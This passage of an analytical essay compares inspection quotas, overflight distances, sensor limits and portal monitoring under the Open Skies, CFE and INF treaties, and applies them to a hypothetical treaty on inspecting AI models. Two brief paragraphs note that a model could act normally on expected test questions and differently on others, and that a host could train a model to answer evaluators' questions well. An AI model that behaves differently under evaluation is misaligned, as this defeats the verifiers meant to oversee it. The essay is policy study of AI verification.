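A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 21 areas and quotas has a slope of 0.38, the same as for the German-American pair, and accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation. Size therefore influences the quotas. But the line would give the United States and Canada about 25 flights each, Russia and Belarus 31, Spain 8 and the United Kingdom 6. The treaty gave the two largest military powers considerably more flights than the line would, Canada about half as many and the United Kingdom twice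 as many.

The negotiators in effect sorted countries into a few classes, with size as one of the criteria. The annex has only six different quotas. The top class contains only the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals and Belarus. The next class has seven members, whose areas run from Britain's 244,000 square kilometres to Canada's ten million. They mostly share military or political weight. Six of the smaller parties have four flights a year, which matches NATO's minimum of one a quarter. Portugal has two, which is below that minimum.

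The same scheme covered later members. Dunay and colleagues list 7 flights for Sweden, the same as Norway, and 5 for Finland. Latvia has 4, the same as Spain, though Spain is about eight times as large.

One part of NATO's 1989 plan did survive. The quotas of the United States (42) and Canada (12) add up to 54, as do those of Russia and Belarus (42 jointly) and Ukraine (12). North America covers about 19.8 million square kilometres and the three former Soviet republics about 17.9 million. The equal totals may be a coincidence, because 12 is a common quota in the annex, but they are what NATO had asked for, and they make Canada's low quota less puzzling. If Canada's quota had been close to the American one, as its land area would suggest, North America would have accepted far more flights than the former Soviet side. The other correspondence, between the two alliances, disappeared with the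 Warsaw Pact. NATO members accept 147 flights in total, compared with 78 for the former members of the pact.

### Percentages in the CFE Treaty

While the Open Skies talks were stalled, the same governments agreed to a strictly proportional rule for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets inspection quotas as percentages of what each party declares.

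The unit of counting is the *object of verification*. This is usually a brigade, a regiment or an air wing that holds weapons covered by the treaty, or else a storage site, repair unit, training establishment or military airfield. Each state had to accept inspections up to the following shares of its objects:

| Period | Share of declared objects |
|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% |
| Each of the three years of reductions | 10% |
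| 120 days after the reductions | 20% |
| Each year after that | 15% |

A state with 200 objects would have had to accept up to 40 inspections in the first 120 days, 20 a year while it cut its forces, 40 in the second checking period and 30 a year after that. If it had disbanded half its units by then, the 30 would have fallen to 15 without new negotiation. Every state had to accept at least one inspection of its declared objects a year, and none had to accept more than half its quota from any one other state.

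Such a rule has a size exponent of 1 by definition, and coverage is the same for every party apart from rounding and the minimum. If the INF Treaty had used the CFE Treaty's long-term rate of 15 per cent, the Americans would have had about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, as they did in the first three years, and the Soviets would have had about 5 in the United States and the basing countries.

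The weakness of a percentage quota is that each state supplies the number it is based on. A state that leaves a regiment off its declaration hides the regiment and also reduces the number of inspections it must accept. The CFE negotiators responded with *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors could ask to visit any area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. The host could refuse, and the number of challenge inspections was itself capped at a percentage of the ordinary ones, 15 per cent at first and 23 per cent in the long term. Each challenge inspection also used up an ordinary one.

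The United States could accept proportional quotas more easily under CFE than under Open Skies, because CFE inspectors would visit American units in Europe but not in the United States. New START, the 2010 American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, returned to equal numbers, with up to 18 inspections a year for each side.

### Equality of status or equality of coverage

The first argument for equal numbers is about status. A government that accepts two inspections for each one it makes looks like a suspect, and its generals will object. The United States shared this concern and insisted on equal rights in the INF talks, even though Soviet inspectors would then make more than four times as many inspections per site as American inspectors would.

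There is also a practical argument, which seems at least as strong, that an equal number needs no agreement on how to measure size. If the INF parties had set the American obligation at 20 inspections a year and scaled the Soviet one in proportion, the Soviet Union would have owed 44 by number of missiles, 57 by number of launchers and 84 by number of sites. Each figure is defensible, and the two governments would have had good reason to argue for different ones. The missile count would also have stopped working as a measure after three years, when both sides had none left.

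The argument for setting quotas in proportion to size is that inspections are meant to produce knowledge, and equal quotas give the two parties unequal amounts of it. The same number of inspections covers a smaller share of the larger party's sites. That party can reduce the share further by spreading its weapons over more sites, unless the treaty freezes the number of sites, as the INF Treaty did. If a state fears one hidden weapon more than a large violation, the share of sites it can inspect matters most, and an equal quota gives the party inspecting the larger country a lower chance of finding that weapon.

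This argument assumes that one inspection reveals as much as another. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that this was true of Open Skies, and noted that the least open society had the most information to reveal. The Americans could learn more from a flight over Siberia than the Russians could from a flight over Nebraska, which they could read about in newspapers. If so, the thinner coverage of the Soviet Union and the greater value of each flight there partly offset each other, and equal numbers were closer to an equal exchange of information than the difference in territory suggests. Nobody has measured either effect, so how far they cancelled out is unknown.

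The choice between equal and proportional numbers depends largely on what the inspections are for. The CFE Treaty capped weapons that were spread among a great many units. Inspectors checked a state's declared totals by visiting some of those units, so the share they saw mattered. Open Skies set no limits on weapons, so there were no violations to detect. Its drafters could treat the number as a mark of rank, and the table of quotas resembles a ranking of powers. The INF Treaty doesn't fit this pattern, because it had violations to detect and still used equal numbers. Equal numbers were workable because inspectors had already seen nearly every listed site once in the baseline round, a total ban made a single missile proof of cheating, and both sides had satellites.

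AI models would be closer to the case of the single hidden weapon. A state may have only a few models worth inspecting, and a dangerous capability in one of them would matter even if all the others were harmless. Suppose one state lists ten models and the other lists two, with an equal quota of four access sessions a year. Evaluators could see at most 40 per cent of the first state's models, but each of the second state's twice. The statistical defence of equal numbers depends on many violations spread over many sites, so it would not help much here.

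## Dividing the inspections among allies and successor states

The passive quotas of 42 flights each, for the United States and for Russia and Belarus together, were only ceilings. The number of flights a country receives depends on how many other members want to fly over it. The negotiators settled that number in a separate list, which was much less equal than the quotas.

### The first distribution of flights

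The list is in Annex A of the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. At first, no state had to accept more than 75 per cent of its passive quota, rounded down to a whole number. The ceiling was therefore 31 flights for the United States and 31 for Russia and Belarus. A quota of 12 became 9, and a quota of 4 became 3. (The annex lists five flights over Poland without explanation, although 75 per cent of its quota of 6 rounds down to 4.) The first distribution was valid until the end of 2003, and the 75 per cent rule remained in force for two more years.

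The table shows every flight that Russia and Belarus could make or had to accept in the first distribution. The annex does not give totals.

| Other party | Its flights over Russia and Belarus | Their flights over it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| France | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey | 2 | 2 |
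| Benelux | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

The United States had twice as many flights over Russia and Belarus as they had over the United States. No other member had a flight over American territory, so the United States had to host only four. Russia and Belarus had to host 28, three below their ceiling.

These numbers reverse the comparison of coverage, where equal quotas meant denser flights over the United States. Under the first distribution, Russia and Belarus received 1.6 flights per million square kilometres, four times the United States' 0.4.

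Russia and Belarus claimed only half the flights they could have had over the United States, although Soviet strategists had cared a great deal about this right. Article III lets each state fly over another as often as the other may fly over it. According to an American government commentary on the treaty, also in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, Russia and Belarus could therefore have claimed eight flights, but they "elected to seek only four" and used the rest of their active quota over other countries. That does not fully explain the decision, because four more flights would have raised their total from 26 to 30, still below their limit of 31. Cost may have been the real reason, since Soviet officials had complained during the talks about the expense of flying to North America.

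### A balance between states or between blocs

Under Article III, each pair of states is entitled to equal numbers of flights over each other, and the first distribution mostly followed this rule. Seven of the twelve parties in the table had the same number of flights in both directions. Benelux, Denmark and Greece each had one fewer flight to conduct than to receive. Each could have claimed one more, which would have used exactly the three unused places over Russia and Belarus.

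The remaining differences nearly cancel out. Excluding Poland, which had not yet joined, NATO members had 27 flights over Russia and Belarus and received 26 from them. This is weak evidence that Moscow and NATO as a whole deliberately bargained for a balance, although NATO's 1989 plan had asked for something similar. Most of the match follows from equal quotas between pairs of states, and the American commentary attributes the distribution to several rules and to what each state asked for.

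The pattern changes when the other former Warsaw Pact members are included. The next table covers all 89 flights in the first distribution. It counts a flight shared by two states once and classes Russia, Belarus and Ukraine as former members of the pact.

| | Over NATO members | Over former Warsaw Pact members |
|---|---|---|
| By NATO members | 0 | 43 |
| By former Warsaw Pact members | 34 | 12 |

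Flights between the two former blocs were unbalanced. NATO members had 43 over former Warsaw Pact states, which had 34 over NATO members. No NATO member in the table had a flight over another, although the treaty allowed France, for example, to fly over Germany. The former Warsaw Pact states did have flights over one another. Hungary and Romania each had one over the other, and Poland could fly over both Russia and Ukraine.

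As NATO grew, more states gave up observation flights over their allies. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Distribution of active quotas for observation flights in the year 2005* lists the flights for that year, when most former Warsaw Pact members had joined the alliance. Romania no longer had flights over Bulgaria, Hungary or Greece, but it had gained a share in one over Russia and Belarus. Poland had given up its flight over Germany and had two over Russia and Belarus. The United States still had eight flights over Russia and Belarus, while they had only two over the United States.

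The legal rule balanced states against each other, but in practice alliances largely determined who watched whom. Each time a state changed sides, it became another likely observer of Russia. The equal passive quotas did not prevent this, but they limited the total number of flights. Without them, Russia and Belarus would have had to accept every flight that some twenty governments wanted to make.

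An AI agreement between two states would avoid this problem as long as their allies did not join. If allies joined with quotas of their own, the state with fewer allies would host far more access sessions than its rival, even if the treaty set the same ceiling for both.

### Yearly redistribution and shared flights

The members could change the first distribution. Each year the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna where every member has a seat, reviews who may fly over whom the following year. It decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection. If the members cannot agree within three weeks on the flights over a country, the previous year's distribution for that country stands.

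Under this fallback, a government that blocks a new distribution only gets the old one again, and the dispute affects one country's flights instead of the whole list. But the fallback did not prevent the year-long break in the treaty's operation that Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem* (2018) reported.

In normal years the procedure worked. *Quota distribution* (Delegation of Germany, 2010), a statement for a treaty review conference, describes a two-day meeting in Vienna where officials from the capitals and the inspection agencies negotiated the next year's flights. The Commission adopted the result each October and rarely had to change it. Full quotas had applied since 1 January 2006, so Russia and Belarus could now receive 42 flights.

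Even so, more states wanted to fly over Russia than the quota allowed, so they shared flights. Annex A already had two shared flights, both over Ukraine, one for the United States and Canada and the other for Italy and Turkey. Sharing was common by 2005, when 21 parties, counting Benelux as one, held rights to 40 flights over Russia and Belarus. With sharing, those rights came to 31 actual flights, exactly the ceiling. One flight served Germany, Spain and Latvia, and the United States shared three of its eight with Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey.

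Former opponents shared flights too. In the same year, Russia and Belarus shared a flight over Georgia with the United Kingdom and one over Croatia with Italy. The Delegation of Germany said that sharing had allowed every member to get the flights it asked for up to 2010.

Sharing flights was easy because all the observers on board wanted much the same thing, and any member could request copies of the photographs afterwards. Sharing also left hosts with fewer flights to prepare for. It would suit AI evaluations less well if each state wanted to run its own secret tests, since partners in a session would learn what the others were looking for.

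### States that counted as one

Under the treaty, Russia and Belarus formed a group of states that shared one passive quota and one active quota. A flight by either country counted as a flight by both. Visitors could fly over Russia, Belarus or both on a single flight, and Article III did not require them to divide their flights between the two. Together, the two countries probably had to accept a few flights fewer than they would have separately, because Romania, which is only slightly larger than Belarus, had to accept six by itself.

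A separate article makes the Benelux countries a single party for most of the treaty's purposes, so they share one quota of six flights. The article does not extend to the Consultative Commission, where each of the three can still block a decision. This arrangement is good for small states because they give up some flights but keep their separate votes.

The members of the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West European states, announced a looser group when they signed. Each kept its own passive quota, but they could redistribute their active quotas among themselves each year. A state normally needs the consent of the country to be overflown to transfer flights to another state, but members of such a group need only notify that country.

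The drafters saw that this could put outsiders at a disadvantage, because one well-equipped country might make flights that Russia had expected from several. In return, a state outside the group may shift its own flights towards any one member. Russia and Belarus could raise their flights over Germany from three to five if they cut their flights over the other members by two.

A group's membership can change only after six months' notice. If the group shares a quota, the new quotas take effect on 1 January after the next annual review. The Open Skies drafters, unlike those of the INF Treaty, had thus planned for states to join and separate.

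### Limits on concentration

Both treaties limited how much of its quota a state could use in one place. Accounts of the Open Skies limit, set in Article III, differ. In the Government of Canada's text, a state may make no more flights over another than half, "rounded up to the nearest whole number, of its own total active quota", or half of the other state's total passive quota, "whichever is less".

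Taken literally, the rule conflicts with the first distribution of flights. Article III defines a state's total active quota as the sum of the flights it may make over all the others. The United States had nine, counting the flight over Ukraine that it shared with Canada. The rule would therefore have limited it to five over Russia and Belarus, half of nine rounded up, but the annex gave it eight. Germany, France and Britain had four flights each, so their limit would have been two, but each had three over Russia and Belarus.

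The American commentary suggests an answer with the example of Germany, which could not use flights from its partners in the Western European Union to make more than six over Russia. Six is half of Germany's total active quota only if that quota is 12, the same as its passive quota. On this reading, the limit is half of the largest number of flights a state could ever hold, so the United States could make up to 21 over Russia and Belarus. The same negotiators wrote the article and the annex, so this is probably what they meant.

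According to the commentary, the limit was meant to ensure wide participation and prevent a few states from monopolising the flights. In practice it mattered mainly for transfers. No state came near the limit in the first distribution, but without it the allies could have given the United States most of their flights over Russia.

The INF Treaty's limit protected the basing countries. Neither side could use more than half of its yearly short-notice inspections in any one of them, which meant at most ten a year in the first three years, seven in the next five and five in the last five. The limit did not apply to the United States or the Soviet Union, so American inspectors could use their whole quota on Soviet territory.

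West Germany had the most to gain from this limit. It had six of the twelve American sites in Western Europe, according to Richter's figures from the first data exchange. Soviet inspectors who wanted to concentrate on the missiles nearest to them would have gone there most often. Even with the limit, they could have visited each West German site more than once a year. The treaty does not explain the rule, but governments that had no inspection rights of their own would understandably not want to host every inspection.

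In an agreement between two states about AI models, a limit of this kind would have to apply to companies. Without one, a state could use all its access sessions on its rival's leading developer, which would bear the whole burden of hosting and have most of its secrets exposed. But evaluators would expect to find the most dangerous capabilities at the leading developer, and under a strict limit they would have to use some sessions on less important models. The INF figure of one half is a reasonable compromise if the state has several serious developers, but it makes little sense if there are only one or two.

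### The consent of the basing countries

On 11 December 1987, three days after signing the INF Treaty, the United States concluded an agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, the five allied basing countries. According to *Agreement regarding Inspections* (1988), the text as published by the American Society of International Law, this agreement was the legal basis for the American promise to admit Soviet inspectors to those countries. The Soviet Union made its own agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

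The five allies consented in advance to inspections for the full thirteen years. When a Soviet team announced an inspection, the Americans had to tell the host government immediately. The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan. It also had to help the team reach the chosen site within the nine hours the treaty allowed. Each host kept a contact point open day and night and had escorts ready at short notice. Richter writes that these duties led the allies to create new units in their armed forces and ministries.

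In return for admitting Soviet inspectors, the host countries kept control of their airspace and of the route to the site. They could escort the inspectors alongside the Americans, ask for a briefing afterwards and, in some circumstances, reject individual inspectors. They gained no right to inspect Soviet bases. The United States remained fully responsible for carrying out the treaty, so it would handle a Soviet complaint about a base in Italy.

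After unification in October 1990, Germany hosted inspections by both sides. It had twelve former missile sites, six American and six Soviet, and its officials escorted both countries' teams. Its verification centre counted 74 inspections at these sites between 1989 and 1998, most of them before June 1991.

Short-notice inspections depended on advance consent. If Belgium could have debated each request, the Americans could not have guaranteed the nine-hour deadline, and a day's delay might have been long enough to move a missile. The same difficulty would arise if a company trained or ran its models in a data centre in a third country. Evaluators would need that country's permission to examine the weights on site, though not to test the models through prompts. The two main parties would therefore need an agreement with the host before the first session. The allies accepted such duties in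 1987 without receiving inspection rights in return, so other hosts may do the same.

### The Soviet Union's successors

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its INF missiles were gone, but almost ten years of short-notice inspections remained. Its former bases and support sites were now in several countries. Sarny, where it had blown up SS-20s, was in Ukraine, and Saryozek, where it had destroyed its shorter-range missiles, was in Kazakhstan.

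The INF Treaty had no article on what would happen if a party ceased to exist. If Russia alone had replaced the Soviet Union, American inspectors would have lost the right to enter sites in the other new states. But each successor could have claimed its own quota if all of them had fully replaced the Soviet Union, and with four inspecting successors the United States might have faced 60 inspections a year instead of 15.

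The governments avoided both outcomes. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan all accepted the duty to admit American inspectors, and they agreed on how to divide the inspections of American sites among themselves. They thus shared one set of rights, much as Russia and Belarus shared one quota under Open Skies. Richter dates the formal agreement between the four and the United States to November 1994, nearly three years after the break-up, but the four had already agreed to continue the inspections.

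Two other successors, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, had one site each. American inspectors visited both sites, and the two states then took no further part in inspections or in the Special Verification Commission, with the other parties' consent. This was sensible, because neither state had anything left to inspect.

Several Soviet INF sites had been in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, including Jelgava in Latvia, where the Soviet side had destroyed 80 cruise missiles. These states did not count as successors, so the treaty no longer obliged any government to admit inspectors to the sites, even though no one had broken a rule. The risk was small because the Baltic states had no reason to hide Russian missiles.

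## Making one inspection worth the same to both sides

Open Skies quotas counted every flight as one, although a flight over Bulgaria could cover at most 660 kilometres and one from Magadan, on Russia's Pacific coast, could cover 6,500. Both treaties therefore had clauses that controlled how much a single inspection could reveal. Some made up for a difference in size or technology, while others gave both sides the same right even though only one had a use for it.

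### How far a flight could go

Under Open Skies, each host country designated the airfields where observation flights could start, and the treaty set a maximum distance for flights from each one. Only the route over the host's territory counted. Crews could stop to refuel, so the limit did not depend on the range of their aircraft. The Government of Canada's text gives these figures for the two largest parties:

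| Airfield | Location | Maximum flight distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Dulles | Virginia | 4,900 |
| Lincoln | Nebraska | 4,800 |
| Travis | California | 4,000 |
| Elmendorf | Alaska | 3,000 |
| **United States, average** | | **4,175** |
| Kubinka | near Moscow | 5,000 |
| Ulan-Ude | eastern Siberia | 5,000 |
| Vorkuta | Arctic, west of the Urals | 6,500 |
| Magadan | Pacific coast | 6,500 |
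| **Russia and Belarus, average** | | **5,750** |

The treaty itself contains no averages, so these and the calculations that follow are arithmetic on its figures. With 42 flights a year each, visitors could fly 42 × 5,750 = 241,500 kilometres over Russia and Belarus and 42 × 4,175 = 175,350 kilometres over the United States. The ratio is 1.38. Russia and Belarus have about 1.76 times as much land as the United States, so the size exponent is

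s = ln 1.38 / ln 1.76 ≈ 0.57

Each side's quota of flights was the same regardless of land area, which corresponds to an exponent of 0. For kilometres of permitted flight, the exponent was a little over 0.5, where 1 would mean strict proportion to area. The United States was still open to closer observation, with about 17,800 kilometres of permitted flight for every million square kilometres of land, compared with 14,000 for Russia and Belarus. Its coverage was 28 per cent denser by this measure, compared with 76 per cent by number of flights.

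The figure of 0.57 assumes that visitors used all the airfields equally, but the observing state could choose its airfield. If every flight over Russia and Belarus had started at Kubinka and every flight over the United States at Washington, the distances would have been 5,000 and 4,900 kilometres, and the correction for size would have almost disappeared. If visitors had always chosen the airfield with the longest distance, the exponent would have been 0.50.

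The distances mattered more for smaller members. The next table shows each passive quota multiplied by the average distance for that country's airfields. The distances for Ukraine and Benelux are in the copy of the annex published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| State or group | Passive quota | Average distance (km) | Total a year (km) | Total per million km² of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
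| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 5,750 | 241,500 | 14,000 |
| United States | 42 | 4,175 | 175,350 | 17,800 |
| Canada | 12 | 5,333 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 2,100 | 25,200 | 41,700 |
| Germany | 12 | 1,200 | 14,400 | 40,300 |
| Benelux | 6 | 945 | 5,670 | 75,600 |

Relative to its size, Germany accepted about eight times as many flights as the United States, but only 2.3 times as many kilometres. Measuring kilometres instead of flights therefore raises the size exponent for these two countries from 0.38 to 0.75. Canada remains the exception, accepting roughly a third as many kilometres for its size as the United States.

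The negotiators may not have set the distances to correct for size. A flight has to be long enough to reach a country's remote parts, so geography alone would have given large countries like Russia longer flights than small ones like Bulgaria. Whatever the intent, the result was convenient, because Moscow and Washington could both point to the quota of 42 flights, while the extra kilometres over Russia were in a list of airfields that few people would read.

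The distances also widened the gap in the first distribution of flights. The United States had eight flights over Russia and Belarus, or about 46,000 kilometres at the average distance, while Russia and Belarus had four over the United States, or 16,700 kilometres. The United States therefore had twice as many flights but 2.75 times the distance.

### What the cameras could see

Open Skies aircraft could carry only four kinds of sensor. The treaty limited each by its *ground resolution*, the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which they still appear separate.

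| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic cameras | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanners, which record heat | 50 cm |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m |

The treaty enforced the 30-centimetre limit by setting a minimum height for each sensor. A sharper lens could resolve 30 centimetres from higher up, so a state with better optics had to fly higher. The treaty also allowed only one panoramic camera, one camera pointing straight down and one on each side.

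The Open Skies Treaty required all sensors to be commercially available to every member. Without this rule, a country with an advanced electronics industry could have formally met the limits and still had better equipment than anyone else. Each state had to declare details such as the focal length and resolving power of its lenses. Before an aircraft type could enter service, any member could help examine it on the ground and in the air.

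The cameras could record the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft, so a flight of average length could photograph at most 575,000 square kilometres of Russia and Belarus (about 3.3 per cent of their land) or 417,500 square kilometres of the United States (about 4.2 per cent). A single flight could in theory photograph all of Benelux. Real flights would have recorded less because of cloud and because the treaty did not require continuous coverage.

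The rules on routes also protected the host. The aircraft could not circle a place or cross the same point twice. Visitors had to give at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival and hand over their route at least 24 hours before take-off. A base commander could not know the route before the visitors had landed, so he might have a day to move something under a roof, but not much longer.

The Open Skies sensor limits gave every member photographs of the same quality, although states without satellites still learned more from them. Both the resolution cap and the shared market for sensors favoured the smaller states, because the cap held back the technically strongest members and the market helped the weakest. They did little to balance the United States against Russia, since both had satellites and could build good cameras.

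### Whose aircraft flew

The talks had deadlocked in 1990 partly over whose aircraft to use. A foreign aircraft might carry hidden equipment, while the host's might carry deliberately degraded cameras. The Western governments conceded, and the treaty let the host insist on its own aircraft. If the host did not insist, the visitors could bring their own or borrow one from another member, so a small state with no suitable aircraft could still use its quota.

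Each arrangement included protections for the other side. When the visitors brought the aircraft, the host could inspect it before the flight and put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. Covers blocked the sensors on the way in and out of the country, and crews could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft. The aircraft could not carry equipment for recording electronic signals. For a short flight in a light aircraft, the visitors had to accept only two monitors and the interpreter, a useful concession to small air forces.

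When the host supplied the aircraft, the visitors inspected the sensors and put their own representatives on board. From 2006, the host's aircraft had to carry every kind of sensor at the best performance the treaty allowed. Before then, a basic set of cameras was enough. The host also had to provide a calibration target on the ground so that the visitors could check the sensors' actual resolution. If the host's sensors failed and cut the flight short, the visitors decided whether it counted against the quota, so the host gained nothing from a breakdown.

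An access session would raise the same question about computers. The owner of an AI model would want to run it on its own machines so that nobody could take the weights, and the visitors would then wonder whether they were testing the model that the owner had declared. Open Skies let the host supply the equipment as long as it met an agreed standard and the visitors could check it. An evaluator might use a set of test questions as a calibration target, but this would be harder than checking a camera, because a model can perform normally on the questions its owner expects and differently on others.

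### Copies for every member

The photographs stayed on board until the flight was over, and nobody was allowed to transmit them from the air. The two sides sealed the film together. If the cameras had produced two original negatives, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep, so there was no reason to load one camera with worse film. If there was only one negative, the observing state kept it and the host could have a complete first copy. Whichever side developed the film had to let up to two officials from the other watch.

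Every other member could then ask for copies made directly from the original film. The observing state had to tell all members about a flight when it told the host, and within seven days of leaving the country it had to send them a report listing the route, the sensors and when each was running. So a member that had no part in the flight knew which pictures existed and could ask for a particular stretch of film.

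The right to request images from other members' flights did more to make members equal than the quotas did. In the first distribution, Greece had no flights over Russia and Belarus, but it could request images from all 28 flights that other members were entitled to make there. A large active quota mainly let a state choose when and where to fly. This equality left the host more exposed, because each flight it accepted could inform some two dozen governments. In return, the host could see exactly what the observing state had photographed, and therefore what that state was interested in.

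Sharing works well for photographs because a picture of an airfield is as useful to one analyst as to another. In an AI agreement, the record of an access session would include the visitors' questions, and a host that kept them could train its next model to answer them well. The agreement could still require both sides to share results in full while letting visitors withhold some of their questions.

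### One short-notice inspection

The INF Treaty controlled how deep an inspection could go by limiting the people, the hours and the tools. In the treaty's first year, ten Soviet inspectors landed at Rhein-Main Air Base near Frankfurt and made Moscow's first request for a short-notice inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*. A team could have at most ten members, including a leader and a deputy, and at least two had to speak the host's language.

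The team leader declared the type of inspection and the site's name and coordinates, and the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. Both countries kept military transport aircraft ready for this.

At the site the inspectors had 24 hours. The team leader and the senior escort could agree on up to eight more, but in the first three years they never did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* lists what a team could bring, all of it carried by hand:

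- tape measures for each inspector (the Americans also had a plumb line and a tape for measuring diameters)
- a flashlight, a compass and tamper-evident seals for each inspector
- four portable scales and two Polaroid cameras for each team
- one radiation detector for each team

With this equipment the inspectors measured storage buildings, garages and trucks to see whether a missile stage could have been inside. If something did not match the treaty documents, an inspector could ask the senior escort to explain it and, if not satisfied, ask for a photograph. The escorts took it with the inspectors' camera and made two prints, one for each side. The photograph went into the signed report, and the two governments decided later whether to take the matter to the Special Verification Commission.

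The INF Treaty's inspection rules were nearly identical for both sides, and the tools were so simple that American technology gave no advantage. Inspectors could use a tape measure because the treaty banned objects of known length and diameter. When a missile was out of sight, simple tools were not enough, and the rules were equal only in form.

The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into bases for the SS-25, and the Americans feared that the SS-25's sealed canister might hide an SS-20. An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Soviet negotiators agreed to let inspectors measure these from outside the canister, and in the summer of 1989 an American team took reference measurements at one base of each kind. Under the rules described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with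 Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet side had to open a canister if its reading differed from the reference by more than 50 per cent. Even if every reading was normal, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The procedure revealed very little beyond the answer to one question, so the Soviet military could accept it. Both sides had the right to use the detector, but only the American teams did, because the United States had no converted bases where a permitted missile might hide a banned one.

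### Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring was the most lopsided case. The Soviet negotiators had said they would keep making the SS-25, and the treaty allowed a missile with a stage that looked like one from the SS-20 as long as the stages were not interchangeable. If either country assembled such a missile, it had to let the other side watch the factory gate. If a country had no such factory, the other side could watch an agreed plant that had once made banned ballistic missiles.

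The second half of the rule applied only to the United States. The plant was Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States designated it "for reasons of reciprocity". According to another part of the same official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Soviet Union chose the plant. The two accounts may describe different sides of one negotiation, since the treaty calls for an "agreed" facility. Neither suggests that anyone suspected Magna of making banned missiles.

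Each side could station 30 inspectors at the gate day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

### What each side learned

At Votkinsk the Americans had to distinguish SS-20 from SS-25 missiles inside closed canisters, which was difficult because the two had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The reliable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan that measured the second stage's length and diameter as the railcar passed through. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened.

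CargoScan did not come into regular use until the end of March 1990, after a dispute over how to operate it, so for the first 21 months the Americans relied on outside measurements and on opening canisters. The eight openings alone were a fairly strong deterrent. If the factory had shipped, say, 80 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, opening eight at random would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten had been SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67 per cent. As with the yearly quota, a small sample is likely to detect a large violation but will probably miss a single one.

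The INF Treaty also unintentionally gave the Americans useful knowledge about the SS-25, a missile it did not limit. Soviet officials had to declare each railcar that carried a missile, so the inspectors at the gate could count the SS-25s as they left and see how fast the factory was working.

The Soviet inspectors at Magna also watched the traffic, walked the fence and measured the loads that the Americans declared. They could inspect any vehicle that carried a missile stage or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. A photograph in the official history shows them in anti-static suits, examining a rocket motor that had just left the plant. They could learn the outer dimensions of some American motors and confirm that the plant, which had stopped making Pershing motors, had not started again. This was weak evidence of American compliance, because a government that wanted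 to build Pershing missiles secretly would have been unlikely to use the one plant with Soviet officers at the gate. The same objection applies less strongly to Votkinsk, because only there could a banned missile have left among permitted ones that looked the same.

The host at Magna was also a private company, which made the arrangement more delicate than an inspection of an army base. A week before the Soviet team arrived, General Lajoie praised the Hercules Corporation for its cooperation, which the official history says came "after a difficult start". According to the Federation of American Scientists, he told the local press that American escorts would accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". AI developers are mostly private companies too, and a government that promised a rival access to their models would have to secure their cooperation.

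### What the monitoring cost

The host built permanent housing for the inspectors, and the inspecting side paid for it. The Americans offered the Soviet team a $1.6 million apartment complex on five acres in West Jordan, about eight miles from the plant, with a swimming pool, a clubhouse and a tennis court. The Soviet Union therefore spent a good deal of money to monitor a plant that had already stopped making what its inspectors were there to look for.

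The Americans lived on about two and a half acres beside the Votkinsk factory. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991 to look after them, wrote that they always had an escort outside the compound and had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave it, and that the Soviets often refused. Each inspector worked several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, watching the traffic.

Continuously monitoring factories was expensive enough to affect cost estimates for the next treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) examined five accords and estimated that START would cost the most, because it involved destroying equipment and continuously monitoring key factories. The estimate for the United States was $410 million to $1.83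 billion at the start and $100 million to $390 million a year afterwards. These figures cover every kind of inspection under START, so they don't show the cost of monitoring a single factory gate.

### Six requests a year

Under the INF Treaty, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the missile shelters at one base to satellites. This right was equal only in wording, because it applied to bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had SS-25s at such bases, but the United States had no missiles of that kind in service, so the Soviet Union had no base to name.

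The requests covered places that inspectors could not enter. Inspectors could visit former SS-20 bases that had become SS-25 bases at short notice and use their radiation detector there. The treaty excluded these bases from the display rule. New SS-25 bases were not on the INF list, and satellite photographs were the only check on them. The right to make requests was due to end when START took effect or after three years, whichever came first. START did not take effect until December 1994, so the requests stopped in 1991.

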